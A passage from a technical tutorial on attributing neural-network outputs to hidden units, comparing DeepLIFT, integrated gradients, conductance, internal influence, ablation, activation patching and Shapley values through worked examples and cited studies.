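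RevealCancel comes closer to the Shapley values when the units' contributions have opposite signs, and for min(a, b) it gives the exact Shapley value of 0.5 each. Chen and colleagues tried to extend this advantage by dividing the inputs at their mean contribution instead of at zero. In the two-unit example, the units change s by −2 and −1, so dividing at −1.5 would separate them and give each its correct half. On a test function with four inputs and one ReLU, the new version was much closer to the Shapley values than Rescale and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

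### Products, attention and normalisation

The rules so far cover weighted sums and functions of one number, but many networks contain other operations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists additions, concatenation, attention and group normalisation as operations where DeepLIFT's assumptions fail and its results can differ from those of integrated gradients. Completeness still holds for additions and concatenations, since the linear rule handles both. Attention and group normalisation multiply quantities that all depend on the input.

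If a and b change by Δa and Δb from reference values a⁰ and b⁰, their product changes by

Δ(ab) = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The first term belongs to a and the second to b. The third exists only because both changed. In the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues gave half of it to each. If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10, from 2 to 12. Of that increase, a receives 4 + 2 = 6 and b receives 2 + 2 = 4.

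For a product of three factors, applying the two-factor rule twice gives a result that depends on how the factors are grouped. Suppose a, b and c all rise from 0 to 1. Grouping the product as (ab) times c gives 1/4 to a, 1/4 to b and 1/2 to c, but grouping it as a times (bc) gives the 1/2 to a. Kakati and Puhan avoid this dependence with a symmetric rule, which gives each factor its own term, half of every term it shares with one other factor, and a third of the term that all three share. In the example, each factor gets 1/3.

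The three-factor rule was needed for VMamba, an image network that scans a picture in four directions and updates a running memory at each position. Each update adds the product of the local feature, a step size and a set of input weights, and the network computes all three from the image. An earlier method for such networks held the step size and weights constant, so the feature received all the credit. The three-factor rule separates the feature's credit from that of the step size and weights, which control how much of the feature enters the memory.

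Attention, the central operation in transformers, raises the same issue. For each position in a text, a transformer computes a weight for every other position and adds up information from those positions, multiplied by the weights. Both the weights and the information depend on the text, so the product rule applies. The softmax that produces the weights consists of exponentials, a sum and a division, which can be handled in turn by the rules for single-input functions, sums and products.

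DeepLIFT can take some work to implement. In the student report *Whatcha lookin' at?*, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied it to BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, which they used to answer questions. They had to write the backward pass themselves because the software library PyTorch could not modify it for modules as complex as BERT's.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and multiplies the results by a common scale, which is smaller when the activations are more spread out. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the multiplication is not, because the scale also depends on the activations. Kakati and Puhan therefore give part of the credit to the scale and pass that part back to all the units that determined it, so a unit can receive credit for making the others' normalised values larger or smaller. With these rules, the contributions in two sizes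 of VMamba added up to the difference in the class score to about one part in ten million.

For max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, the 2016 rule gives all the credit to the neuron with the largest activation on the actual input. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 5 on the reference, and 2 and 0 on the actual input. The maximum falls from 5 to 2 because the second neuron's activation dropped, but the rule credits the first, which requires dividing by zero because that neuron's activation didn't change. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), proposed using the Shapley values of the maximum instead, which here give the whole change of −3 to the second neuron.

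Software packages differ in the rules they offer. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe an R package that offers both Rescale and RevealCancel. It can treat max pooling as averaging in the backward pass, and its Deep SHAP uses at most 100 references by default. They point to innvestigate, Captum, Zennit and shap for attribution methods in Python. *ONNXExplainer* (2023) applies a DeepLIFT-based approximation of Shapley values to networks stored in ONNX, a format for moving models between software libraries.

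Cutting the network at a chosen layer lets a package that scores only inputs score that layer's hidden units. The layer's recorded activations then serve as the input, and its activations on the reference input serve as the reference. Comparing the sum of the contributions with the target's difference from its reference value is a useful check, because the two will often differ if the package has no suitable rule for a layer.

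### Hidden conflicts

A unit can have a contribution of zero because nothing reached it or because two strong influences cancelled. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the second case. Its example is a neuron in a network that estimates heart attack risk. The neuron computes ReLU(0.9p − w), where p is 1 if the patient has chest pain and w is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron outputs 0, as it does for the reference patient, who has neither. Rescale therefore gives both symptoms a score of zero, even though the neuron would have output 0.9 if w were 0.

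Dejl and colleagues call inputs like p and w conflicting when one at least partly reverses the other's effect. The size of the conflict is the smaller of the two opposing effects, which is 0.9 here. RevealCancel gives p a score of 0.45 and w a score of −0.45, which reflects the conflict but at only half its size.

Their own method, CAFE, keeps separate positive and negative scores throughout the network instead of a single net score. The user chooses how much of the cancelled effects to include by setting a constant between 0 and 1. At 1, p gets 0.9 and w gets −0.9 in the example. At 0.5, they get the same scores as with RevealCancel, and at 0 both get 0. The positive and negative scores still balance, so completeness holds at every setting. Unlike DeepLIFT, CAFE also reports scores for the biases.

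Cancellation appears to be common. Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49% of neurons in fully connected networks and 30% in transformers were in conflict, based on models trained on seven tabular datasets. They counted inactive neurons with nonzero inputs. This measure is rough because it could include neurons whose inputs all pushed them down, and it leaves out active neurons in which large effects partly cancelled.

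On the same data, they tested how well the scores predicted changes in the output when they altered the inputs. With its constant set to 0.5, CAFE matched or beat every comparably fast method in the fully connected networks. In the transformers, it beat them on five of the seven datasets. The comparison included Rescale but not RevealCancel, so it's unclear how much CAFE adds to the existing rule for inputs that cancel out.

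Conflicts between hidden units may also help diagnose unfamiliar inputs. Dejl and colleagues trained an image network on pairs of digits, one above the other, that both indicated the correct label. They then replaced the lower digit with either a random digit or a picture of clothing. Both changes lowered the network's highest class score by a similar amount, so that score alone could not distinguish them. But conflicts among the hidden units increased more with the random digit, which was evidence for the wrong label.

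## Integrating gradients from the reference to the input

DeepLIFT avoids the saturation problem by taking one large step from the reference to the actual run. The integrated gradients method takes many small steps between the same two points and uses the ordinary gradient at each one, so it needs no special rules for products, attention or any other operation that standard software can differentiate.

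### Why the contributions add up

Let F be the target as a function of the input, x the actual input and x′ the reference. The method moves the input in a straight line from x′ to x, so that at a fraction α of the way the input is x′ + α(x − x′). Sundararajan and colleagues define the contribution of input component i as

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The integral is the average gradient along the line, so a contribution is the component's total change multiplied by its average gradient. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average slope is 1/2 and the input changes by 2, so the contribution is 1, which equals the output's full increase.

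Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, component i moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σ_i ∂F/∂x_i × (x_i − x′_i)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the contributions.

ReLUs have a kink at zero, where their gradient is undefined. If the path only crosses a kink, the scores are unaffected, because a single point adds nothing to an integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the scores for networks with ReLUs and maxima coincide with those for smooth approximations of the same networks. If the path runs along a kink, as it does for min(a, b) when a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the scores depend on the slope that the software uses at zero, as they do with DeepLIFT.

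Some of DeepLIFT's rules are special cases of this method. For a product ab, the average gradient with respect to a is the average of b along the line, which is halfway between b's values at the reference and the input. Each factor therefore gets half of the term ΔaΔb, as in DeepLIFT's 2016 rule. With three factors, the method reproduces the symmetric rule that Kakati and Puhan use for VMamba. Like the Rescale rule, the method gives all the credit for min(a, b) to the smaller activation if both start from 0, because that activation is smaller along the whole line.

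The straight line is only one possible path from x′ to x. Every path gives contributions with the correct total, but different paths can divide that total differently. Similarly, a walker who climbs from a valley to a hut gains the same height on every route, but the route determines how much of that height the walker gains going east and how much going north. Economists had earlier faced this problem when dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Integrated gradients corresponds to one of their solutions, the Aumann-Shapley method.

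### A straight line between activations

To score hidden units, we split the network at the layer of interest, so that F(x) = G(H(x)). H turns the input into the layer's activations, and G turns those activations into the target. In the two-unit example, H turns x into h1 and h2, and G(h1, h2) = min(1, h1 + h2).

Layer integrated gradients applies the method to G alone, as though the activations were the input. Write h for the activations on the actual input and h′ for those on the reference. The contribution of unit j is

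(h_j − h′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

The contributions add up to G(h) − G(h′), which equals F(x) − F(x′).

Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, use this formula with zeros as the reference activations. Their network uses ReLUs, which never output less than zero, so they take zero to mean a feature is absent. They also note that a unit can have a negative contribution even when the class score rises. The positive contributions then add up to more than the rise.

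In many layers, it is less obvious which activations represent the absence of a feature. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) raises this as an objection to layer integrated gradients. Using the activations from a reference input partly answers the objection, because the network does produce those activations.

However, the points in between may be activations that no input produces. Halfway along the line in the two-unit example, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.5. No input produces that pair, because h2 is 0.5 only when x is 1.5, and then h1 is also 1.5. The method therefore relies partly on how the later layers respond to activations they never receive.

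### Conductance

Conductance avoids such impossible combinations by moving the input and letting the activations follow. Dhamdhere and colleagues start with integrated gradients for the input and work out how much of each component's contribution flows through a given hidden unit. By the chain rule, the gradient for input component i is a sum over the units in the layer:

∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂G/∂h_j × ∂h_j/∂x_i

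Each term in the sum belongs to one unit. Putting unit j's term into the formula for integrated gradients gives the share of component i's contribution that passes through unit j. The sum of these shares over all input components is the unit's conductance:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂h_j × ∂h_j/∂x_i) dα

This formula is slow to compute directly because it contains the derivative of every unit with respect to every input component. Standard software efficiently computes the gradients of one output with respect to many inputs, but here each hidden unit counts as a separate output. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to their software, and the computation still scaled so badly that they limited one test to 100 images.

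In their 2018 paper on hidden neurons, Shrikumar and colleagues found a way around the problem by rearranging the formula:

1. Move the sum inside the integral. The factor ∂G/∂h_j is the same for every input component, so it can stand in front of the sum: Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j × [Σ_i ∂h_j/∂x_i × (x_i − x′_i)] dα.
2. Read x_i − x′_i as a speed. It is the rate at which component i moves as α grows.
3. Apply the chain rule to the bracket. Each term is the unit's sensitivity to one component times that component's speed, so the whole bracket is the rate at which the unit's own activation changes, dh_j/dα.

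The result is

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j × dh_j/dα dα

The individual input components no longer appear. Like layer integrated gradients, conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer, but its path is the curve that the activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. The curve starts at h′ and ends at h, so the conductances in a layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′).

In practice, a sum over n steps replaces the integral. If x^(k) is the input after k of the n steps, then

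Cond_j ≈ Σ_k ∂G/∂h_j × [h_j(x^(k)) − h_j(x^(k−1))], for k from 1 to n, with the gradient taken at x^(k)

Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass gives the gradients for all units in the layer at once. The total compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, and is about the same as for ordinary integrated gradients.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* that a unit's activation can rise and fall again along the curve. Suppose a unit rises from 0 to 1 while its gradient is 3, then falls back to 0 while its gradient is 1. Its conductance is 3 − 1 = 2, but layer integrated gradients would give it zero because its activation is the same at both ends.

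### The two-unit example

Layer integrated gradients moves the activations in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). At a fraction α of the way, their sum is 3α, and y stops rising when that sum reaches 1. Both gradients are therefore 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest, so each averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the activation changes of 2 and 1 gives contributions of 2/3 and 1/3, the same as DeepLIFT's.

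For conductance, x moves from 0 to 2, and the path has two halves:

| Stretch of the path | Gradient for each unit | Change in h1 | Change in h2 | Added to h1's score | Added to h2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x from 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole path | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conductances are 1 and 0. The conductance of h2 is 0 because h2 does not change on the first half of the path, and its changes on the second half no longer affect y.

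Each result matches one of the divisions in the first section. Scaling both activations up together gives 2/3 and 1/3, while moving the input and letting the activations change with it gives 1 and 0. Because h1 always comes first on the input's path, conductance doesn't reflect that h2 could raise y to 1 without h1.

The choice of reference can change which unit ranks first. If the reference is a black image, the straight path to a photograph consists of that photograph at increasing brightness. A unit that switches on only when the picture is bright may receive no conductance if the class score has already levelled off by then.

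Conductance and layer integrated gradients agree if the later layers are linear, because each unit then gets its constant gradient times its change in activation. They also agree if the activations move in a straight line. When they differ, conductance is better suited to tracing how a change in the input reached the output, and layer integrated gradients to studying how the later layers processed a set of activations. Layer integrated gradients also works with reference activations that no input produces, such as all zeros.

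### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave the change in activation out of the score. Their measure, internal influence, is the average gradient of the target with respect to a unit:

Influence_j = ∫ ∂G/∂h_j P(x) dx, with the gradient taken at H(x)

The distribution of interest, P, determines which inputs enter the average and how they are weighted. If P contains only a single photograph, the influence is the plain gradient. P can also cover all photographs of cats, or the points on the line from a reference to the actual input.

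On the line from x = 0 to x = 2, both units in the example have a gradient of 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so each has an influence of 1/2. The whole score for h2 comes from the half where h2 is inactive, and it measures how a small change in h2 would have affected the output there.

The two influence scores of 0.5 add up to 1 only by coincidence. If h2's activation were half as large and the next layer gave it twice the weight, the network would compute the same y, and layer integrated gradients and conductance would stay the same. But h2's gradient would double, raising its influence to 1 and the total to 1.5. Influence scores for two units are therefore hard to compare unless their activations have similar scales.

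A unit's influence can also seem to have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that computes −x and then passes the result through a unit that copies it. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The copying unit's influence is +1, but its conductance is −1, which matches the change in the output.

Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, so it need not be complete. They add that even some measures that do attribute an outcome are incomplete. Game theory has two indices of power, only one of which is complete, and the appropriate one depends on how statistically independent the players are. Their reply is convincing as far as sensitivity goes. In the copying example, raising the unit's activation would raise the output, so +1 is the correct sensitivity, but it is the wrong value for dividing up a fall that has already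 occurred.

Internal influence has an advantage when P consists of real photographs. Leino and colleagues require that a score depend only on how the network behaves on inputs from the distribution, because its behaviour on other inputs is unpredictable. An average over photographs of cats meets this requirement in a useful way, whereas a path from a black image passes through pictures that may never have appeared in the training data.

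### Similar names in software

Shrikumar and colleagues named their version of conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients". *Algorithm Descriptions*, the current guide to the widely used attribution library Captum, uses that name for integrated gradients with a hidden neuron's activation as the target. Those scores measure how much each input component contributed to the neuron's activation. Captum calls the quantity in the 2018 paper Layer Conductance, and its Layer Integrated Gradients integrates along the straight line between activations.

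According to TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, the InternalInfluence function in another library, TruLens, multiplies the average gradient by the activation unless the user switches this off, so its default differs from Leino and colleagues' formula. In the two-unit example, multiplying the influences of 1/2 by the activations of 2 and 1 gives scores of 1 and 1/2, which add up to 1.5 and match neither layer integrated gradients nor conductance. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, a guide to the library Alibi, lists an option for scoring a hidden layer but doesn't specify which path the activations follow.

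Scoring h1 and h2 in the two-unit network, with the input set to 2 and the reference to 0, can show which attribution method a function implements. Scores near 2/3 and 1/3 indicate integration along a straight line between activations, 1 and 0 indicate conductance, and 1/2 and 1/2 indicate internal influence without multiplication.

### From a patch of the image to the units

Conductance credits a unit for everything in the picture that acts through it. Someone looking at a street scene may instead want to know which units carried the effect of one traffic light. Lundstrom and colleagues answer this by restricting the sum over input components to a patch S of the image:

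Cond_S,j = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂h_j × [Σ_{i in S} ∂h_j/∂x_i × (x_i − x′_i)] dα

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(p − q), where p comes from the patch and q from the rest of the picture, and the target is twice the unit's activation. On the reference, p and q are both 0. On the photograph, p is 3 and q is 2. The unit's activation rises from 0 to 1, and its conductance is 2. That conductance is the sum of a contribution of 6 from the patch and −4 from the rest of the picture. Ranking by conductance could therefore rank this unit low even if the patch affects the target mainly through it.

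The rearrangement of 2018 doesn't apply directly, because the bracket no longer covers all the input components and so isn't the unit's rate of change along the path. It is, however, the rate at which the unit would change if only the patch moved. Let d be a list of numbers equal to x_i − x′_i inside the patch and 0 outside it. The bracket is then the derivative of h_j in the direction of d. Software can estimate it by nudging the input a little in that direction and recording how much each activation changes. If ‖d‖ is the length of d and u = d/‖d‖, the sum over N steps is

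Cond_S,j ≈ ‖d‖ × Σ_k ∂G/∂h_j × [h_j(x^(k) + u/N) − h_j(x^(k))], for k from 1 to N, with the gradient taken at x^(k)

Each step needs one extra forward pass through the first part of the network, which covers every unit in the layer. The method never computes the derivative of each unit with respect to each pixel. To check the result, Lundstrom and colleagues also score each unit for everything outside the patch. N is large enough when each unit's two scores add up to roughly its conductance.

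### How many steps

The sums are approximations, and too few steps can distort the scores. With one step, the formula for conductance uses only the gradient at the actual input, so both units in the example score 0. With five equal steps, h1 scores 0.8 and h2 scores 0. With 25 steps, h1 scores 0.96.

The result also depends on where in each step the software takes the gradient. For conductance, Captum uses the start of the step, not the end. With the same five equal steps, that would give 1.2 and 0.2 in the example. Averaging the gradients at the start and end of each step, known as the trapezoidal rule, gives 1 and 0.1. According to Xplique's *Integrated Gradients*, the library uses the trapezoidal rule for input scores because it is more accurate than taking the gradient at the start of each step.

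For integrated gradients on inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total attribution within 5% of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. Captum and Alibi default to 50 steps. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, the number of forward and backward passes is the number of steps times the number of examples, so scoring 1,000 images at 50 steps takes 50,000 of each.

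The completeness check also measures the numerical error here. For both layer integrated gradients and conductance, Captum can report the convergence delta, which is the gap between the sum of the contributions and F(x) − F(x′). In the example, the gap is 0.2 with five steps and 0.04 with 25. If the gap is too large, using more steps reduces it.

As with DeepLIFT, individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct, so it is also worth doubling the number of steps and checking that the scores and their ranking stay the same. Internal influence scores have no fixed total, so of the two checks, only doubling the steps applies to them.

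### Noise along the path

Scores can look noisy even when the integral is accurate. In deep networks, the gradient often fluctuates sharply between neighbouring inputs, and the method includes those fluctuations in the sum. Using more steps does not remove the noise, because it only measures the fluctuations more precisely.

One remedy is to average the scores over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. Captum offers this as a "noise tunnel" that works with any of its attribution methods. The averaged contributions add up to the average output over the noisy copies minus the output on the reference, which may differ from F(x) − F(x′).

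Another remedy is to change the path. Lundstrom and colleagues describe one method that avoids regions where noise accumulates, and another that starts with a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Conductance can use such paths too, because its formula needs only the activations and gradients at each step. But a different path may switch the units on in a different order, so the scores may change for reasons unrelated to noise.

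## Replacing units with reference values: ablation and Shapley values

DeepLIFT and the path methods infer a unit's effect from slopes. An experimenter can also measure the effect directly by changing the unit's activation, running the rest of the network again and recording what happens to the target. This is ablation, and it takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the actual input and record the target.
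2. Replace one unit's activation with a fixed value. For a channel, replace the whole grid.
3. Recompute the later layers and record the target again.
4. Subtract the new target from the original one. A positive result means that the unit's activation had raised the target.
5. Put the original activation back and move on to the next unit.

The procedure needs no gradients, so it also works for measures such as accuracy, which counts correct answers and has no useful slope. Researchers have applied it to a network that plays Space Invaders. However, it is slow, because a network with 17,216 channels needs 17,216 reruns per image, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Gradient-based approximations to ablation are faster but less exact.

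If the later layers are linear, a unit's ablation score is its weight times the difference between its activation and the replacement value, so ablation agrees with DeepLIFT and the path methods. In other networks, ablation scores may differ from those of the other methods and need not add up to the target's difference from reference.

### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is the simplest replacement, but the unit may never output zero on real inputs. Suppose a unit's activation h lies between 4 and 6 on every real input, and the later layers compute h + 10 × ReLU(3 − h). On real inputs the ReLU outputs 0, so the output is h. When h = 6, replacing it with its mean of 5 lowers the output by 1, but replacing it with 0 raises the output from 6 to 30. Replacement with zero therefore gives the unit a score of 6 − 30 = −24, although on real inputs a higher activation always means a higher output.

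Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this side effect spoofing. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried, which is what the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also insert false or contradictory information. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the network's predictions least on average over a set of inputs. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to supply one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. All three constants delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so spoofing must account for the extra damage from zero and the mean.

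The mean is not a fully neutral reference value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that replacing an activation with its mean removes only the information that varies across the averaged inputs. A mean over street photographs, for example, preserves whatever a channel does for all street photographs. Copying the activation from another randomly drawn input also preserves what the inputs have in common.

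A third option is the unit's activation on the reference input, which DeepLIFT uses. If the reference is a paired input, the procedure is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the units that represent the landmark, they run the model on "The Louvre is in", save its activations and copy them into the Colosseum run. A unit matters if copying its activation moves the scores from "Rome" towards "Paris". Units that only encode that the sentence is in English should have similar activations in both runs and score close to zero. Pairing the sentence with its Italian translation would pick out those units instead.

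Researchers have not agreed on one replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired inputs because these allow precise comparisons and tend to keep the activations more realistic. Li and Janson object that suitable pairs can be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments but repeats them with the mean because zero is arbitrary.

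For attribution, the choice of replacement value usually depends on the question. To explain why the output differs from the output on a chosen reference, one should use the activations on that reference. Li and Janson's constant suits the question of how much the network depends on the information in a unit over a whole set of inputs.

### Redundant units

In the two-unit example, the replacement is each unit's activation at x = 0, which is 0. There are four combinations:

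| h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the first section noted, removing one unit at a time misses both of them, so both score 0.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads supply much of the signal for the correct name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the scores of the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to the margin, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' individual effects.

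One remedy is to start from the reference run instead and restore one unit's actual activation. In the two-unit example, restoring h1 raises y from 0 to 1, and so does restoring h2. Both units now score 1, so the method detects both but counts the same increase twice.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the effects of restoring and removing each attention head in several language models. Restoring one of GPT-2 small's three main heads raised the margin by 2.58, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.29. When the paired sentences differed by a single word, the two rankings of heads were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With less similar pairs, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. They show that the gap between the two scores depends on how much the activations differ between the paired sentences and how strongly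 the later layers curve between those activations, so a linear network would have no gap.

### The Shapley value

Removal tests a unit while all the others are on, and restoration tests it while they are all off. The Shapley value also covers the cases in between. Let v(S) be the target when the units in the set S have their actual activations and the rest have their reference activations. Switch the units on one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change it produces. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders of the n units:

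φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of units that come before unit i in the order. For the two-unit example there are only two orders:

| Order | Credit to h1 | Credit to h2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2, then h1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whichever unit comes first earns everything, so the Shapley value, unlike DeepLIFT, ignores that h1's activation is twice as large as h2's.

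Completeness holds because the credits in any one order add up to the target's full change from all units off to all units on. The units can come from different layers, in which case the credits of all scored units together add up to this change, instead of each layer's credits adding up to it separately.

### Sampling orders

Exact computation requires the target for every combination of units. Two units have 4 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 200 have more than 10^60. Researchers therefore sample:

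1. Draw a random order of the units.
2. Set all units to their reference activations and record the target.
3. Switch on the next unit in the order, rerun the network and credit the unit with the change. Repeat until all units are on.
4. Draw a new order and start again. After m orders, average each unit's credits.

This takes m × (n + 1) runs. Unlike Deep SHAP's estimate, this one has no systematic error, but it has random error, which halves when the number of orders quadruples. In the two-unit example, h1's credit is either 0 or 1 in each order, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. The completeness check can't detect this error, because the credits add up to the right total after even a single order.

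Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, recommend at least 100 random orders, based on trials with artificial games and a model of voting in the UN Security Council. They used Shapley values to shrink a digit classifier with 40 hidden neurons, retraining it briefly after each cut. Down to about twelve neurons, the method of choosing which to remove hardly mattered, since the remaining neurons could compensate for the lost ones. Below that, removing the neurons with the lowest Shapley values preserved more accuracy than removing random ones or those with the smallest weights.

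### Neuron Shapley

At 100 orders, a network with 17,216 channels would need 1.7 million runs. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used two shortcuts to score the channels of Inception-v3, an image classifier of this size. They attributed accuracy on a batch of images instead of the score for one image, and they replaced each removed channel's output with its mean.

The first shortcut is to stop running the network once its accuracy has collapsed. For each order, Ghorbani and Zou start with the intact network and remove its channels in turn. Accuracy collapses after they remove about a tenth of the channels at random, so they assign zero to all later removals. This saves more than 90% of the runs.

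The other shortcut is adaptive sampling, which finds the 100 most important channels. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each channel's value and stops sampling a channel once its interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-largest estimate. On a smaller network, this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed and produced almost the same ranking.

The values were concentrated in very few channels. Removing the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for harmful channels. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the channels with the most negative values raised accuracy on the faces of black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original test data fell only slightly.

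Bringing accuracy down to chance took twice as many channel removals when channels were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Shapley value. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 channels left an accuracy of 20% with Shapley values and 64% with conductance. This test favours the Shapley value, which is an average of changes in accuracy after removals of the same kind. Conductance divides up the difference in output between an input and its reference, and a good division of that difference need not be the best guide to which channels to remove.

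Ghorbani and Zou report similar running times for the two methods on 100 machines, 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 for conductance. But they computed conductance separately for each channel. With the rearranged formula from the previous section, their 100 images at 50 steps would take 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes for all channels together, so conductance can be computed much faster than they report.

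### From digit classifiers to a language model

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied a multi-perturbation method to three very different kinds of unit, sampling random orders and replacing removed units with zero. Keinan and colleagues had developed the method for small networks two decades earlier.

They first trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights. The penalty made the networks rely on a few neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest contributions reduced the penalised networks' accuracy to chance, while the other networks still classified half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 instead did not reduce the penalised networks' accuracy. The size of a neuron's weights was an unreliable guide to its contribution, and the two were almost uncorrelated in networks of about 50 neurons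 trained without a penalty.

The largest test was on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight subnetworks called experts. For each piece of text, a router chooses two experts per layer. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. The scoring used 1,000 random orders and took just under nine days on one graphics processor. One expert in the first layer stood out on all the tasks. Removing it reduced accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in its layer had little effect.

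They then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally got about 65% right. Without the 40 highest-scoring experts, it got none right. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. The scores therefore also indicated which experts mattered for problems harder than those used to compute them.

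The third network generated pictures of faces with 1,987 filters, each producing one channel. Every colour value of every pixel in 32 faces was a separate target. This takes less computation than it may seem to, because each run produces the complete pictures and so supplies all the targets at once. Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. Removing a group of filters that contributed to teeth closed the lips of a smiling face. Removing the groups for teeth and eyes together left a dark patch around the eyes.

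### States the network never meets

One objection to ablation is that it puts the network into states that no input produces. In the two-unit example, removing h1 leaves h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, but h2 is 1 only when x = 2, and then h1 is 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying single activations between enough natural runs will produce some combinations outside the natural range, unless the natural activations fill a box in which every combination can occur. Shapley values make this problem worse because most orders include states with large parts of the network missing. Stier and colleagues concede that not every subset of neurons may be meaningful.

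Grant and colleagues reply that an unnatural state is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs, like the ReLU that turned an output of 6 into 30. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags replacements that lie more than two standard deviations from a component's usual activations, after allowing for correlations, and marks them as suspect if they also have a large effect on the output. But important units have large effects too, so a flag doesn't prove that the score is wrong, though it is a reason to try another replacement.

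There is also evidence that severe ablation can be informative. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model of GPT-2's size and set all but eight components at one position in the text to zero. The model still predicted the same next token when the right eight were kept, but never did in 115 attempts with eight random ones. Early stopping also limits the problem in Neuron Shapley, because the values come almost entirely from runs in which most of the network is still in place.

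The path methods are not free of the difficulty either, since the activations or inputs along their paths may also be unnatural.

### What an average conceals

Because the Shapley value is an average, very different networks can produce the same scores. The table compares three output formulas, with activations of 2 and 1 and a reference of 0 for both units. In each case the output rises from 0 to 1:

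| Output | Loss from removing h1 or h2 | Gain from restoring h1 or h2 | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| min(h1, h2) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
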